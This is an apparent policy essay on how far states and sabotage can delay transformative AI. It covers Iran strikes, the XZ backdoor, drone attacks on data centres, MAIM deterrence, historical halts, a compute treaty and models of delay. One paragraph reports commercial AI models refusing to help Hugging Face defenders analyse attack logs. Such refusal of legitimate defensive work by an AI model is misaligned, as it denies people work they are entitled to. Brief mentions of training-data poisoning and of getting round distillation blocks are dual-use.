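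Inspectors can't tell which is closer to the truth. They visited Iranian facilities almost every day before the strikes, but by November 2026 they had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they can't locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. They also don't know exactly where an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The attackers destroyed a lot of equipment but lost their best independent source of information about what remained.

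Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Collins's research on laser builders and Waldinger's on German departments support his claim that know-how can be destroyed. Killing scientists may cause delays that estimates based on uranium and centrifuges don't include, but nobody has measured such delays in Iran.

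### The XZ Utils backdoor

Attackers can also target open software by joining the people who write it. XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files, comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years, mostly alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The following year, accounts that nobody has traced to real people complained that Collin was working too slowly and urged him to share control. Collin had mentioned problems with his mental health, and Jia Tan was offering help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

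Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its owner run commands on other people's machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual. He published a warning on 29 March 2024. The affected releases had mainly reached test editions of Linux and some continuously updated ones, and distributors soon went back to earlier releases. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Many security researchers suspect a state, because few others would spend more than two years on such a plan.

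Freund could trace the fault partly because the code was open to him, but he had not been looking for a backdoor. If he had been a little less curious, the backdoor would probably have spread to far more important systems.

Development of XZ continued after the attack. Collin removed the backdoor and published a clean version two months later. Jia Tan had contributed to the program's development because a backdoor is only useful if people keep installing the software. A restricting actor who wanted to slow open development would instead need users and volunteers to give up on a project. But they can usually return to an earlier copy of the software, although the extra checks and suspicion of newcomers take time that volunteers would otherwise spend on improvements. Researchers have shown that tampered training data can change an AI model's behaviour, so open datasets need similar care.

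### Drone strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because the site ran work for the American military. Amazon did not comment on that claim.

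Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Nearly 60 Amazon services went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*, and banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing app reported disruption.

The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. The Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

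These were general cloud sites, and the customers that reported trouble were not frontier AI developers. The strikes show that cheap weapons can put a modern data centre out of use for at least six months. They are weaker evidence of how long an attack would disrupt the owner's other work, since Amazon could direct customers to other regions and planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure that year.

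An AI training run may be easier to resume than a bank's service if a recent copy of the weights survives elsewhere. The chips would be the larger loss. xAI said it built its first large data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, which suggests a rich company could replace a site within months if it had the chips. The delay would be much longer if it had to wait for new chips, or if the attacker could also block its orders.

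### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed that the threat of sabotage could restrain the race to build advanced AI. Three Americans wrote the paper: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of AI far more capable than humans, because it might give the rival overwhelming military power or escape control and endanger everyone. A government that raced ahead would therefore expect others to sabotage its project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking its data centres.

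"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage its projects. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers and that governments should make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities. The threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and disable it, and if the government behind the project believes that they would.

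Satellites can easily spot large data centres, but not what happens inside them. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments watching chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in methods. Hendrycks and his colleagues were most concerned about AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help. David Abecassis of MIRI worries that rivals who waited for that stage might have too little time to act, and he favours earlier and clearer limits. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals don't need perfect information, because AI companies are large and hard to secure against spies.

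The second premise is that sabotage would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and a co-author doubt that an attacker could be confident of stopping a project. The history of attacks on nuclear programs supports them, since most of the attacks caused delays of months or a few years and the targets learned to hide their work. Hendrycks and Khoja don't think one attack has to end a project, since a rival could attack again. In a race where a few months matter, repeated small delays could erase a lead. But each attack would give the target a reason to move its work underground and share less with outsiders, as Iraq and Iran did.

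The third premise depends on how much risk a government would take. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, but a state following MAIM would have to strike first, against a danger that might never appear, and could start a war by doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison was never meant to be exact, and that a threat can deter even if the other side is unsure when it will be carried out.

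Fuhrmann and Kreps offer some support for MAIM. They found that fear of retaliation and international condemnation did not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes in the way earlier writers had assumed. However, the United States considered attacking China's programme during the Cold War and decided against it. An open attack on American or Chinese data centres would be a major strike on the territory of a nuclear-armed great power, and no state has carried out such a strike to stop a technology. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it also seems less likely to stop a well-funded project.

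### Why open development is a harder target

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is aimed at a few large projects with known owners. Open development gives an attacker fewer such targets because the knowledge is already in many places. An attacker could eliminate a closed laboratory's model by destroying its only copies. But if 10,000 people have downloaded an open model, an attacker who managed to delete 99 per cent of those copies would still leave 100, and anyone who had one could put the model back online.

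Threats are also less useful against a scattered community. A government warned that its national project will be sabotaged if it goes too far can promise to hold back, but no one can make that promise on behalf of programmers in fifty countries. Attacking such a community would also mean acting inside many states at once, including friendly ones.

This protection mostly covers work that is already public. The next strong open-weight model will probably come from a company such as Moonshot or Meta, which needs large data centres to train it. An attack on those data centres could delay the model's release by as much as an attack on a closed developer of the same size would delay its model. Developers can spread training over many small sites instead, but slow connections between them make this difficult. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines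 across three continents, but Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters.

Open projects can also depend on very few people. Millions of machines used XZ, but one tired volunteer decided who could change it. An actor trying to restrict a project might find it easier to wear down or win over such a person than to attack the users. However, others with the time and skill could copy the code and carry on under a new name.

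## Whether a restriction holds when states compete

A government that halts a technology at home can't be sure its rivals will do the same. Vinge thought this uncertainty would defeat any halt. People who disagree often cite stories of halts in three empires where one government could decide for tens of millions of people. Historians now doubt large parts of all three stories.

### Halts by a single ruler

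Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming dynasty sent seven fleets through the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He, some as far as East Africa. Then the court stopped paying for them. Human Progress, a website run by the free-market Cato Institute, presents the story as a warning against pausing AI. In its version, the government burned the fleet to protect the existing social order, and China fell behind Europe for centuries.

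That account treats the ban on private overseas trade and the end of the state voyages as one policy. The dynasty's founder had already banned private overseas trade in 1371, so Zheng He made all his voyages while the ban was in force. It lasted until 1567, when officials who had failed to stop smuggling began to license merchants at a port in Fujian. The court never revived the state voyages, though there is no good evidence that anyone burned the fleet. Historians disagree about why the voyages ended, but the reasons probably included the cost, the rebuilt Grand Canal (which made seagoing grain ships less necessary) and the Mongol threat in the north. A foreign rival may therefore have helped to end the voyages by making the court spend money on land defences.

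AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that China's decision to end its treasure voyages delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years. The Portuguese reached India by sea in 1498, 65 years after the last Chinese fleet came home. But the estimate assumes that China would have founded colonies, and Zheng He's fleets mostly collected tribute.

Japan is the best-known case of a country said to have given up a weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, claimed that the Japanese abandoned guns from 1637 until American warships arrived in 1853. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

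Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject Perrin's account. The lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 firearms among villagers in the main parts of his domain in 1634, and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer.

The authorities mainly regulated who could wear swords in public and whether people used weapons on one another. An order of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that took up arms in a dispute over land or water. Villages also supervised their own guns. One village stopped a man from using his gun because the villagers thought him selfish, and gave it to someone they trusted.

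Military guns changed little in this period, but peace explains this better than a ban does. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who argues that peace had made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Japan had almost no wars in which to test better guns, and from 1635 its government forbade its subjects to travel abroad. After 1853 Japanese domains hurried to buy Western rifles, and in 1868 some domains used them to overthrow the government.

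*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story that Ottoman sultans banned printing in 1485 and again in 1515 to a rumour in early modern Europe. According to the paper, Ottoman writers adopted the story in the nineteenth century and historians repeated it in the twentieth. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed.

Printing in Turkish and Arabic came late. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press in 1727, with a decree that lists as many as ten benefits of printing. The press printed books from 1729 to 1742, but Ayalon dates the real beginning of printing in these languages to the nineteenth century. Schwartz notes in *Book history, print, and the Middle East* that printing had been commonplace in Europe since the early sixteenth century.

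The decree did not produce a rush of new presses, which suggests that a ban had not been holding back strong demand. Historians have suggested other obstacles, including a well-developed trade in handwritten books and the difficulty of casting type for joined Arabic letters. The empire had been quick to adopt European cannon. Rivalry between states seems to spread a technology fastest when a state without it could lose a war, and few rulers feared that a lack of printed books would lead to defeat.

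### Europe's many rulers

The Ming court could end China's voyages with one decision. Christopher Columbus took his plan to Castile after the king of Portugal turned it down, and Castile eventually paid for it.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, generalizes from such cases in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Europe had dozens of rulers, so a thinker who offended one could move to another's territory or publish there. The Inquisition forced Galileo to recant in 1633 and confined him to his house, but a publisher in Leiden printed his next major book in 1638. A ruler who persecuted talented people also risked losing them to rivals. Mokyr doesn't think political division was enough by itself. Scholars also shared Latin and wrote to one another across borders, so an exile could keep his readers.

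Critics point out that Europe was divided for about a thousand years before its economies pulled ahead, and that India was divided for long periods without an industrial revolution. Division also brought frequent wars, which killed skilled people and destroyed workshops. The Chinese developed movable type and used the compass at sea under the Song dynasty, when one government ruled most of the country. But the Song had powerful enemies on their northern border, so this example could support either side.

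Mokyr's argument applies better to cheap technologies than to expensive ones. Galileo needed a printer and Columbus needed three ships, but an AI developer who falls out with one government needs another that can provide tens of thousands of chips, and few could. Published weights are more like Galileo's book, since a server in almost any country can host them.

### Why rulers block innovation

Innovation usually makes a country richer and gives its ruler more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that rulers may still block it because it can weaken their hold on power. For example, new industries can create rich people outside the court and bring workers together in cities, where they can organise.

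A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *m* measure how well a ruler's position protects him from domestic rivals. If he blocks an innovation, his chance of losing power is ½ − *m*, or zero once *m* reaches ½. If he allows it, his protection is halved, so the chance is ½ − *m*/2, or zero once *m* reaches 1. Staying in power is worth 100 to him without the innovation and 120 with it, and losing power is worth nothing.

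| Ruler | Chance of losing power if he blocks | Chance if he allows | Value of blocking | Value of allowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many strong rivals (*m* = 0.1) | 40% | 45% | 60 | 66 |
| Few rivals, but insecure (*m* = 0.5) | 0% | 25% | 100 | 90 |
| Fully entrenched (*m* = 1) | 0% | 0% | 100 | 120 |

Only a ruler who is neither fully entrenched nor facing many strong rivals blocks the innovation. A ruler with many strong rivals may soon lose power anyway, so he accepts the innovation for the extra revenue. A fully entrenched ruler can allow the change and stay in power. The ruler between these extremes has the most to lose, because he is safe only as long as nothing changes.

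A foreign threat can lead the ruler in the middle to allow the innovation instead of blocking it. Suppose a country without the innovation has a 20 per cent chance of losing a war that would remove its ruler, and the innovation eliminates this danger. The value to him of blocking then falls from 100 to 80, while allowing is still worth 90.

Nineteenth-century Russia, one of Acemoglu and Robinson's cases, roughly fits this pattern. Its government was slow to build railways, partly because some ministers feared social unrest, and the country had only about 1,000 kilometres of track in 1855, when it was losing the Crimean War. The tsar's officials learned from the defeat that an army without railways could not supply itself even on its own territory. By 1880 Russia had more than 20,000 kilometres of track.

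If American and Chinese leaders see AI as a source of military power, the model suggests that neither will block it at home as long as they fear each other. Each may still restrict what the other can get, as most of their measures do. But a foreign threat pushes a ruler towards a technology only if having it makes him safer, and a leader persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that having AI does.

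### Nuclear non-proliferation

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Decades after that deadline, only nine states have them, according to an article in Asterisk by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the funder Longview Philanthropy. Forecasters had mostly assumed that any country that could build a bomb would.

The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, both wanted to keep the number of countries with nuclear weapons small. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty was weak at first because France and China stayed out, as did several countries with active weapons programmes.

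In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment whose sale requires international inspection in the buyer's country. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* explains that suppliers had to act together because, if their conditions differed, buyers would go to whichever supplier asked for the least.

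The superpowers also reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Countries outside these alliances faced threats of sanctions or attack. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs.

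We can't attribute the whole difference between Kennedy's forecast and the actual count to the controls, because some of the countries he worried about may never have wanted a bomb. Robichaud himself thinks that most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks of building one and decided against it. But the controls and guarantees changed that balance, and a growing belief that respectable countries don't build nuclear weapons probably helped too.

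The superpowers worked together to keep other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but they still had 57,000 between them at the end of the Cold War. Non-proliferation is therefore good evidence that rivals can cooperate to keep newcomers out, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a technology in which they compete. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to stop others from building frontier AI long before they agreed to stop building it themselves.

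Additional nuclear weapons are also worth less to a country once it has enough to retaliate after a surprise attack. BlueDot Impact's collection notes that AI has no obvious point at which further improvements become less valuable, so each side may always want a better system. It also quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre on why some weapons bans last. Germany and Britain did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War because each could retaliate and the rule was simple. Their attempts to avoid bombing civilians failed, partly because the exact limit was unclear.

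### The American nuclear power stall

The United States largely stopped building nuclear power stations without banning them. Construction of the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina began in 1978. American builders did not complete any reactor begun after that until 2023, when they finished one at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to provide 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has provided about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

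AI Impacts blames the stall on safety rules and argues that they also slowed reactor research worldwide. For example, China's experimental molten salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat, while the 1960s American reactor it is based on produced 7. On this view, much innovation comes from a few places with the right people, money and laws, and if regulation ruins one of them, the work may not move elsewhere.

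Other causes contributed to the stall. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made large plants expensive to finance, and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident increased public opposition. The stall was never global, since France, South Korea and China kept building plants.

American leaders could also tolerate the halt because nobody expected to lose a war to a country with more reactors, and power companies could burn coal and gas instead. A government that thinks AI will decide military power would find a halt harder to tolerate. The nuclear case still helps to answer the writer Nora Belrose, who worries that a lasting ban on AI would require a world government and might lead to permanent tyranny. Ordinary regulators held back American nuclear power for 45 years while the rest of society carried on. Belrose could fairly reply that those regulators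 never had to stop other countries from building reactors.

### Parallel restriction in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China each tightened control over AI without a treaty between them. Open models remain available, because American controls exempt published weights and China has promised automatic licences for them.

If both governments closed these routes, Mistral in France and the Swiss public consortium could still publish. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore would be worse off, because they built their national models on Qwen. A supplier building its own frontier model to replace Qwen would need many advanced chips, which American rules can also restrict. Open models would probably survive but fall further behind the best closed ones.

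Such a parallel restriction would be unstable. The first country to resume publishing could win over the other's users, and it would gain more if the other held back more completely. Both governments might still keep the restriction if they feared that criminals or terrorists would misuse open models against them. Without an agreement, though, neither could be sure how long the other would hold back.

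### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want a treaty because they expect partial halts to fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Their draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

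To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips anywhere else. If 16 chips ran at 40 per cent of their full speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

10²² ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

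A hidden cluster of this size could therefore exceed the lower limit in weeks but would need years to reach the upper one. Better methods would weaken this protection. If they keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years developers could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model using 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore also restricts research. According to the draft, inspectors could keep track of the people involved, because only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI.

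An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody has yet built tamper-resistant hardware that can reliably report how a chip is being used. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and then sanctions. If these measures failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project.

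The draft demands much more from the leading powers than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Both would have to stop advancing their own technology and admit a rival's inspectors to valuable sites. The United States and the Soviet Union set some precedent by agreeing to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. But those treaties let each side keep thousands of warheads, so a violation was less likely to be decisive. The training limit is also less simple than a ban on poison gas, because officials would have to keep arguing about how many operations are too many as methods improved.

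The authors admit that the political will for their plan doesn't exist, and propose reaching it in stages. They also accept that governments could abuse central control of chips and surveillance of researchers, but reply that superintelligence in private hands could leave between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. That may be right, but an agreement run by two governments also concentrates power, and developers in other countries would have little say in it.

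### Whether the power to restrain AI is shrinking

Robichaud draws some comfort from how slowly non-proliferation developed. It took about three decades, and shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, for weak rules to become strong ones. Barnett doubts that governments will have as much time with AI. He lists developments that would make AI harder to restrain, and judges whether governments could reverse them.

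| Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| States refuse inspections or won't enforce limits | Yes |
| Chips spread to places that governments can't monitor | With difficulty |
| Developers learn to train large models across many small sites | With difficulty |
| Better algorithms reduce the need for computing power | Almost impossible |
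| A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |

A government that stopped a dangerous model before its release would have no known way to prove to a rival that every copy of the weights was gone, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Each side would have to keep watching for secret use, including on small clusters, so a halt is much easier to enforce before such a model exists. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return in advance.

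Barnett's argument applies mainly to restrictions that allow almost no exceptions, and he accepts that his measures matter less to governments willing to accept less certainty. AI Impacts expects algorithms to improve far more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. In that case, the training limit would last longer than current trends suggest, if the pause began before AI systems could do most of the research.

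Barnett wants governments to prepare now by requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chip production in few places, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These measures would cost far less than a halt, but they could also help a government with worse motives. If small developers had to rent all their computing power from a few companies with large data centres, officials could shut down an open project by ordering those companies to refuse it.

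## How long a restriction delays transformative AI, and for whom

Nobody can observe when transformative AI would have arrived without a restriction, so the delay cannot be measured directly. But one can calculate how much delay a given loss would cause if research and investment followed simple rules. These calculations use illustrative percentages and growth rates, so they can show which kinds of loss matter most, but not what any government could achieve.

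### Losing part of the research effort

A restriction might remove a share *f* of the effort that goes into AI research, for example by cutting off funding or driving people out of the field. If speed were proportional to effort, losing 30 per cent of the effort would make research 30 per cent slower. The real loss is probably smaller, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computers. Economists often allow for this by raising effort to a power *L* between 0 and 1. The restriction then multiplies the speed of research by

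(1 − *f*)ᴸ

If *L* is 0.5, a field needs four times the effort to go twice as fast. Losing 30 per cent of the effort multiplies the speed by the square root of 0.7, which is about 0.84. Work that would have taken five years then takes about six (5 ÷ 0.84).

| Share of effort lost | Years needed if *L* = 0.25 | If *L* = 0.5 | If *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
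| 30% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 15.8 | 50 |

Nobody knows the right value of *L* for AI. This hardly matters when the loss is small, but with a loss of 90 per cent the delay could be about four years or 45, depending on *L*.

The share lost is also hard to judge, because it should measure useful effort and not just the number of people. Studies of scientists cut off from foreign work suggest that a few outstanding researchers can account for much of a field's progress. But a dismissed researcher who finds a similar job abroad doesn't reduce the world's total research effort.

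A restriction may not last the whole five years either. If others replace the lost effort after *s* years, the delay is only *s* × (1 − (1 − *f*)ᴸ). With the same 30 per cent loss (*f* = 0.3) and *L* = 0.5, a two-year restriction delays the result by about four months.

### A single loss and a lower growth rate

Computing power and money are different from a fixed body of researchers because developers keep adding more of them. Suppose an input grows by a factor *G* each year and its owners suddenly lose a share *f* of it. They have 1 − *f* of the old amount left, and growth brings them back to where they were after

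ln(1/(1 − *f*)) ÷ ln *G* years

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. At fivefold growth, losing 90 per cent costs ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.4 years. Losing half costs about five months, and even losing 99 per cent costs less than three years.

These delays are short because most of the equipment in a fast-growing industry is new. At fivefold annual growth, developers bought four-fifths of what they own within the past year, and they will buy four times their present total in the next. An attacker who destroyed nearly everything they own now would therefore eliminate less than a fifth of what they would otherwise own a year later.

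The calculation assumes that growth resumes at its old rate. If an attack frightened investors or destroyed chip factories as well as chips, growth might be slower afterwards. It might be faster if the attack persuaded a government to spend more, as Israel's raid on Osirak apparently did in Iraq.

Slower growth in computing power causes a longer delay when more growth is needed. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold rise takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 5, or 4.3 years. At 2.5-fold growth it takes 7.5 years, a delay of 3.2 years. For a millionfold rise, the delay would be about 6.5 years. A one-time loss of 90 per cent of computing power would delay either rise by only 1.4 years if growth stayed fivefold.

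To cut the annual growth of AI computing power from fivefold to 2.5-fold through sabotage, an attacker would have to destroy half of the world's AI computing power every year. This is the main reason lasting control over the supply of chips, electricity or investment matters more than one successful attack. Such control is also much harder to achieve, because the restricting actor has to keep out smugglers and new suppliers year after year.

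When transformative AI is close, the single 90 per cent loss can delay developers more than slower growth does. If they need only one more year of fivefold growth, cutting growth to 2.5-fold a year delays them by about nine months, less than the loss would. The two delays are equal when developers need a little under two years of fivefold growth.

Better methods can undo much of the delay from slower hardware growth. If they triple what developers can do with the same computing power each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, useful computing power grows fifteenfold a year without the restriction and 7.5-fold with it. A thousandfold rise then takes 2.6 years without the restriction and 3.4 with it, so the restriction delays it by less than a year, compared with more than three years if methods did not improve. But researchers need chips to test new methods, so a hardware shortage would probably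 slow the methods too.

### Who finds a substitute first

So far the calculations have treated all developers as one group, but a restriction rarely delays everyone equally. A wealthy laboratory that loses access to a model may have several ways to get an equivalent, and a small university may have none. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the main routes:

- developing a similar model independently;
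- stealing the weights, or getting them from someone who leaked them;
- distilling the model through its public service;
- buying access through an intermediary;
- using a model that a competitor or a foreign developer has released.

Distillation lets a developer train on a stronger model's answers without access to its weights, which saves some of the work of finding out what good answers look like. It works only while the stronger model remains available, and it works badly for skills that model refuses to show. A laboratory can therefore make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding its model's reasoning, though a determined customer can open new accounts.

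Commey's mathematical model starts with a laboratory that already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds it, "sophisticated adversaries", such as hostile state agencies and organised criminals, will look for a substitute. So will many scattered defenders, including the people who maintain and protect software. Each group has an acquisition rate, λ (lambda), which works like a constant chance of success over time, so the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years.

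In Commey's baseline, the adversaries reach transformative AI at a rate of 0.95 per year and the defenders at 0.70. The adversaries therefore wait 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43, a difference of about four and a half months. Because the waits vary, the defenders would still reach it first about 42 per cent of the time. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and did not estimate them from data.

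When a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose each of three routes has a rate of 0.25 per year, so that any one alone would take four years on average. Their combined rate is 0.75, which makes the average wait 16 months. If the laboratory closes one route completely, the wait rises only to two years, so blocking a single route gains little time if the others stay open.

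Commey's main result, which he calls access inversion, is that withholding a capability gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate is higher. He measures access as the time each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. At the baseline rates and his discount rate, adversaries lose about 27 per cent of the access that immediate release would have given them, and defenders lose about 33 per cent.

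The laboratory still has reasons not to publish. Release also helps people with few skills and little money who would otherwise have no access, and some of them will misuse the model. The laboratory can't take the weights back if publishing proves to be a mistake. In Commey's baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access for about 1.7 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Publishing immediately with safeguards is a close second, and permanent control is clearly worse than either.

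Those rankings depend heavily on values that nobody has measured. Permanent control was best in 18 per cent of the 2,048 combinations of values Commey tried. That share rose to 32 per cent when he allowed a wider range of values and fell to 8 per cent with a narrower range. These percentages don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

Some of Commey's assumptions are also doubtful. Acquisition rates are assumed to stay constant, although a substitute surely becomes easier to build as the field advances. Each group is assumed to have either an adequate substitute or nothing. The baseline also assumes that everyone can use a published model immediately, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for running Kimi K3. Commey also tested a version with delays between publication and use.

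For open models, the most important assumption is that the two groups find substitutes independently. When Moonshot publishes weights, an intelligence agency and a hospital can download them on the same day. A single release can end the wait for both groups, so the difference between their delays may be smaller than Commey's baseline suggests, at least among those with enough hardware.

After an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff wanted AI systems to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey notes that this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the incident shows that a safeguard meant for attackers can also block defenders, and that the delay for defenders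 can be very short when an open substitute already exists.

Restricting open models may delay transformative AI longest for countries without AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with the processors AI needs. The others can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller open one and adapt it on ordinary servers. Gomes expects that if open releases stopped, some users would turn to foreign services or smuggled chips, and regulators would see less of what they did.

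The cost of getting answers at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, according to figures Gomes quotes. Gomes argues that falling prices won't solve the problem, because cheap answers don't give a country the ability to train a model or adapt one to its own needs. That is true, but many users only want the answers, and their wait may be shorter than he implies.

### When the restrictor is the dangerous party

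In Commey's model, a laboratory withholds its AI system to keep it from adversaries. But the dangerous party could be the one withholding, such as a government that wants to keep a powerful system for its own use. The restriction doesn't delay that government, because it already has the system. The open community then takes the place of the model's scattered defenders, and the government's head start lasts as long as the community has to wait for a substitute.

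At the baseline rate of 0.70, the head start would average 1.43 years. About a quarter of the groups looking for a substitute would still lack one after two years, and about an eighth after three. The difference between 1.05 and 1.43 years no longer matters, because both figures are for outsiders.

Commey considers a similar case, in which a hostile state already has an equivalent model. Withholding the laboratory's version leaves the state as capable as before and deprives defenders of a useful tool. He concludes that withholding it is justified only if this prevents enough misuse by others to outweigh that loss. The same applies when the hostile state itself imposes the restriction, which does not protect the public from the state but may still protect them from ordinary criminals.

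A malign government would also want to know which of the community's routes to close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate of 0.70 per year combines 0.40 from foreign releases, 0.20 from distillation and 0.10 from independent development. Stopping independent development would lengthen the average wait from 17 months to 20, while stopping foreign releases would lengthen it to 40. The government might therefore gain more from persuading or threatening a few foreign developers than from policing thousands of its own researchers.

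The restriction wouldn't delay transformative AI if the government already had it. It would only lengthen the period in which nobody outside the government could study the system, defend against it or build another. If the government had not yet finished its system, cutting off the open community could slow the government's work too, depending on how much it had relied on the community's work.

### How far open models trail closed ones

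In practice, open models have matched closed ones after a fairly short delay. Several groups measured this delay in 2026 by finding an older closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on science, mathematics, reasoning, programming and computer security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only computer security. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December 2026, has the newest figures.

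| Measured by | Open models | Skills tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
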